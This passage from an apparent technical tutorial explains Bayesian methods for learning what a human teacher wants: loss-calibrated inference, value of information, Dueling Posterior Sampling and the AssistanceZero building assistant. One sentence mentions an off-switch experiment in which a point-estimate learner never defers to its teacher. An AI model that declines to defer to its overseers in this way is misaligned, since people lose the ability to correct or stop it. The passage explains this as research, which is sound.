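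The learner cannot calculate d directly because it doesn't have the true posterior. Lacoste-Julien and colleagues therefore use a form of expectation maximization. They first convert losses to positive utilities by subtracting them from a large constant M. The algorithm then alternates between two steps:

1. Hold the action fixed, and fit q to the posterior multiplied by the utility of that action.
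2. Hold q fixed, and choose the action with the highest average log utility under q.

Like other uses of expectation maximization, this can get stuck at a wrong answer. Suppose M is 101 and the algorithm starts with "keep running". The utility of running is 101 if the plant is safe and 1 if it melts down, so the first step lowers the probability assigned to a meltdown from 8.4% to 0.09%. Running then looks better than shutting down, and the algorithm wrongly stops there. A much larger M avoids this error in this example but brings the method closer to ordinary variational inference.

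Lacoste-Julien and colleagues tested a simplified version on 100 artificial classification problems, using a Laplace approximation in the first step. It did slightly better than the plain Laplace approximation in several of the tests where one kind of mistake carried a larger loss than the other. Expectation propagation, which ignored the difference in losses, did better than both. When the losses were most unequal, the average excess loss, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.189 for both Laplace versions and 0.003 for expectation propagation. Using a more accurate general-purpose approximation helped far more than adapting a poor one to the losses. *Loss-calibrated expectation propagation for approximate Bayesian decision-making* (Morais and Pillow, 2022) introduced a method that combines the two approaches.

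A loss-calibrated approximation is meant only for the decision it was fitted to. A learner that may face new options or receive more feedback has to keep the data so that it can refit the approximation.

### Why asking is harder than acting

The value of a question is the improvement it is expected to bring to later decisions. For a question x with possible answers y, it is

$$\text{VOI}(x) = \sum_y P(y \mid x, D)\, \max_\pi \sum_h P(h \mid x, y, D)\, V_h(\pi) \;-\; \max_\pi \sum_h P(h \mid D)\, V_h(\pi)$$

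where h is a joint hypothesis and V_h(π) is the value of policy π if h is true. For every possible answer, the learner has to update its posterior, find the best policy under the new posterior, and work out how good that policy would be.

Suppose the household assistant can ask the teacher whether they prefer the garden or the bakery, and the answer is right 73% of the time.

| Answer | Probability of the answer | New probability of "garden" | Best action | Expected utility |
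|---|---|---|---|---|
| Garden | 0.61 | 0.88 | Buy the pass | 1.92 |
| Bakery | 0.39 | 0.50 | Plan the visit | 1.35 |

Asking the question raises the average from 1.56 to 1.69, a gain of 0.14 when calculated from the unrounded values. If interrupting the teacher would lower the average by less than that, the assistant should ask.

This calculation takes a few lines with two hypotheses and two answers, but in the full problem it becomes a triple integral over hypotheses, answers and resulting behavior, which Cederborg and Oudeyer call completely intractable. Deciding whether to ask also depends on more of the posterior than choosing an action does. If two posteriors have the same averages, the best immediate action is the same under both, but only the wider one gives the learner a reason to ask. This is why the learner with a point estimate never deferred to the teacher in the off-switch experiment.

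#### Information gain

The usual substitute is *information gain*, the expected drop in the entropy of the posterior. The learner still has to consider every answer, but it no longer has to plan for each one.

Information gain is a poor guide to which question to ask when the learner is uncertain about things that don't affect its decision. Suppose the assistant could instead ask whether the teacher prefers jazz or folk music, which are equally likely, and would get a fully reliable answer. This question has an information gain of 0.69, while the question about the garden has 0.09. But the answer about music cannot change what the assistant does about the pass, so the question has zero value. A learner with joint hypotheses is especially prone to this problem, because it can gain a lot of information about a teacher's habits or beliefs that doesn't affect any choice it faces.

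A learner can also choose poorly if it considers only the value of a single question, even when that value is exact. If "garden" starts at 50%, one favorable answer raises it only to 73%, and the assistant would still plan the visit, so the question is worth nothing by itself. Two favorable answers would raise the probability to 88% and make the pass worth buying, so asking twice is worth 0.07. A learner that looks only one question ahead would never ask the first one, but a learner that chooses questions by information gain would.

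Researchers have also tried *volume removal*, which means choosing the question expected to eliminate the largest share of the hypotheses. Barnett, Freedman and colleagues (2023), in *Active Reward Learning from Multiple Teachers*, argue that this may be a poor guide for choosing which of several teachers to ask, because a more reliable teacher's answers remove more volume but don't always leave the learner with more accurate beliefs. Suppose one option is better than another by either 0.5 or 3 points. A teacher with β = 20 picks the better one almost every time either way, so the answer doesn't show how large the gap is. A teacher with β = 1 picks it 62% of the time if the gap is 0.5 and 95% of the time if it is 3, so the learner can estimate the gap from how often this teacher makes mistakes.

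Barnett and colleagues choose the teacher whose answer should leave the learner with the smallest error, measured by squared distance or by log loss. Minimizing expected log loss is the same as maximizing information gain. Their method did better than always asking the most rational teacher, but it assumes the learner knows every teacher's β.

### Dueling Posterior Sampling

A learner can avoid calculating the value of information by using Thompson sampling, as the robot-tuning toolbox POLAR does. When the learner is uncertain, its random samples from the posterior differ, so it tries different things. As it becomes more certain, it settles on one policy. Novoseller, Wei and colleagues (2019), in *Dueling Posterior Sampling for Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, apply this to a learner that knows neither what its actions do nor what the teacher wants. Each round has five steps:

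1. Draw one set of transition probabilities and one set of rewards from the posterior.
2. Compute the best policy as if both were true.
3. Repeat the first two steps with a new draw to get a second policy.
4. Carry out both policies, and ask the teacher which of the two resulting paths was better.
5. Update the posterior with the observed transitions and the teacher's answer.

The learner draws transitions and rewards separately. This is correct here if the two are independent in the prior, because the learner sees every transition and the teacher compares only what actually happened, so neither kind of evidence makes them dependent in the posterior. Drawing the unknowns separately would be a mistake with the drinks machine.

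#### From one answer to many rewards

The teacher judges whole paths, so the learner has to work out which steps deserve the credit. Novoseller and colleagues use Bayesian linear regression. For each comparison, x lists how many more times the second path used each state-action pair than the first did, and y is ½ if the teacher prefers the second path and −½ otherwise. The learner draws rewards from a Gaussian with

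$$\hat r = M^{-1}\sum_i y_i x_i, \qquad \text{covariance } c^2 M^{-1}, \qquad M = \lambda I + \sum_i x_i x_i^\top$$

where λ ≥ 1 sets the strength of the prior and c widens the distribution enough for the proof to work.

Suppose the first path stops twice at the bakery and once at the garden, the second does the reverse, and the teacher prefers the second. Then x is (−1, 1), and with λ = 1 the estimated rewards are −0.17 for the bakery and 0.17 for the garden. With c = 1, the variance of their difference falls from 2 to 0.67, while the variance of their sum stays at 2 because a comparison gives no information about the overall level. The next draw ranks the garden higher with probability 0.66. Two independent draws disagree 45% of the time, and when they do, the learner tests the garden against the bakery again.

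This Gaussian is itself an approximation, because it treats a yes-or-no answer as a noisy number.

#### The guarantee

Novoseller and colleagues measure performance by *regret*, the total utility lost compared with always following the best policy. They prove that, with high probability, the expected regret after T steps grows at a rate of

$$S\sqrt{2AT\log A}$$

where S is the number of states and A the number of actions. Regret per step therefore shrinks toward zero. They describe this as the first such guarantee for reinforcement learning from preferences, to their knowledge.

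The proof assumes that the probability of preferring a path rises linearly with its advantage in utility, instead of following the Bradley-Terry curve. The guarantee is also asymptotic, and its rate is loose in practice. With six states and two actions, the formula for the rate gives about 10√T after T steps. Under the linear assumption, two paths can differ in utility by at most ½, so if each path has 50 steps, no learner can lose more than T/100. The formula falls below that limit only after about a million steps.

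In simulations with software-generated preferences, the method learned much faster than the formula suggests. It clearly outperformed an earlier preference-based method in three environments and was competitive with a learner that received the true numerical rewards. Versions that replaced linear regression with Gaussian processes often did best, although the proof does not cover them.

Acting on one sample is risky when a mistake is irreversible, as with the season pass. It suits problems where the learner gets many attempts and a bad one does little harm.

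### AssistanceZero

The off-switch experiment used a small assistance game. In larger ones, the teacher also works on the task while the learner tries to help, and both share a reward function that only the teacher knows. Earlier work mostly considered about ten or fewer possible goals, but in *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) built a game with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals.

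The game is a simplified version of Minecraft. The person sees a blueprint of a house, and the assistant doesn't. Both can move, place blocks and break them on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 locations. Each correct change earns 1 point and each incorrect one loses 1.

#### Prediction and planning

The assistant uses a neural network with a memory of everything both players have done so far. The network has four outputs:

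- the probability of each type of block at each location in the finished house
- the probability of each action the person might take next
- the assistant's own policy
- an estimate of the total future reward

The first output is an amortized posterior over goals. During training the program has access to the blueprint, so it can adjust the network to give the correct blocks a higher probability. The network represents the posterior with only 11,000 probabilities, one for each of ten block types at each of 1,100 locations. These don't capture relationships between locations, such as two walls probably being made of the same material. This doesn't affect the choice of the next move, because the reward for placing a block depends only on what the blueprint has at that location. If the network gives stone a probability of 0.7 at an empty location, placing stone there is worth 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4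 on average. If the probability is below 0.5, doing nothing is better.

To look further ahead, the assistant uses Monte Carlo tree search, which simulates many possible sequences of moves and concentrates on the promising ones. The method extends AlphaZero, the Go and chess program, to a setting where the person's actions and the goal are unknown. In each simulated step, the algorithm draws a human action from the network's predictions and averages the reward over the predicted goals. It then reruns the network with the simulated actions added to the history. If the simulated person places stone in one wall, the predictions for the other walls can change too, which partly makes up for the missing dependence.

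#### The model of the person

The assistant trains with a simulated person, so it can only learn to interpret behavior that the simulation reproduces. Laidlaw and colleagues compared eight models of the person, using 18 recorded sessions with five people. A reinforcement learning model that approximates Boltzmann-rational behavior had a prediction error (cross-entropy) of about 12, compared with about 2 for a model trained to imitate the recordings. But the imitation model built more slowly than real people. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore trained their final assistant with a model that combined imitation with tree search, which predicted almost as well and built at a realistic speed. Assistants trained with the purely reward-based models did worst, which is direct evidence that a poor feedback mapping can make a learner less helpful.

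#### Comparison with other assistants

The main baseline was PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm that improves a policy by trial and error without a separate model of the goal. Two other baselines used training methods similar to those used for language models. One predicted what the person would do next and did it when confident, like code autocompletion. The other started from the same predictions and then learned to imitate a human expert assistant.

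| Simulated person | Assistant | House completed | Person's building actions | Share built by assistant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation | None | 71% | 200 | – |
| Imitation | Best PPO version | 74% | 191 | 7% |
| Imitation | AssistanceZero | 80% | 158 | 27% |
| Imitation with search | None | 90% | 245 | – |
| Imitation with search | Autocompletion | 90% | 240 | 2% |
| Imitation with search | Imitation of an expert | 90% | 241 | 3% |
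| Imitation with search | AssistanceZero | 93% | 179 | 26% |

Laidlaw and colleagues think PPO failed because it had to learn to predict the goal and act on its predictions at the same time, from very noisy rewards. Early in training, most changes to the building are wrong, so PPO learned to do almost nothing. AssistanceZero avoided this by separating prediction from action. It performed just as well when it skipped the tree search after training and followed its policy directly, so its advantage did not come from extra computation during the game.

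#### The study with people

Sixteen participants each built one house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with the assistant that imitated an expert, with AssistanceZero, and with a human expert, in random order. They did not know which assistant they had. On a scale from 1 to 5, they rated the imitator's helpfulness at 1.7, AssistanceZero's at 3.1 and the human expert's at 4.0. They needed significantly fewer building actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Participants were impressed by how AssistanceZero learned from corrections, such as when a wall was too high and it removed the remaining extra blocks after the person broke one or two.

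This is good evidence that an approximate posterior over an enormous set of goals can support useful decisions. The comparison with the imitator is less informative, because the imitator learned from only nine sessions of expert help, while AssistanceZero could practice in simulation. Laidlaw and colleagues also did not report whether the predicted block probabilities were accurate. Every participant worked from a fixed blueprint, so the assistant never had to help someone who was mistaken about what they wanted or changed their mind.
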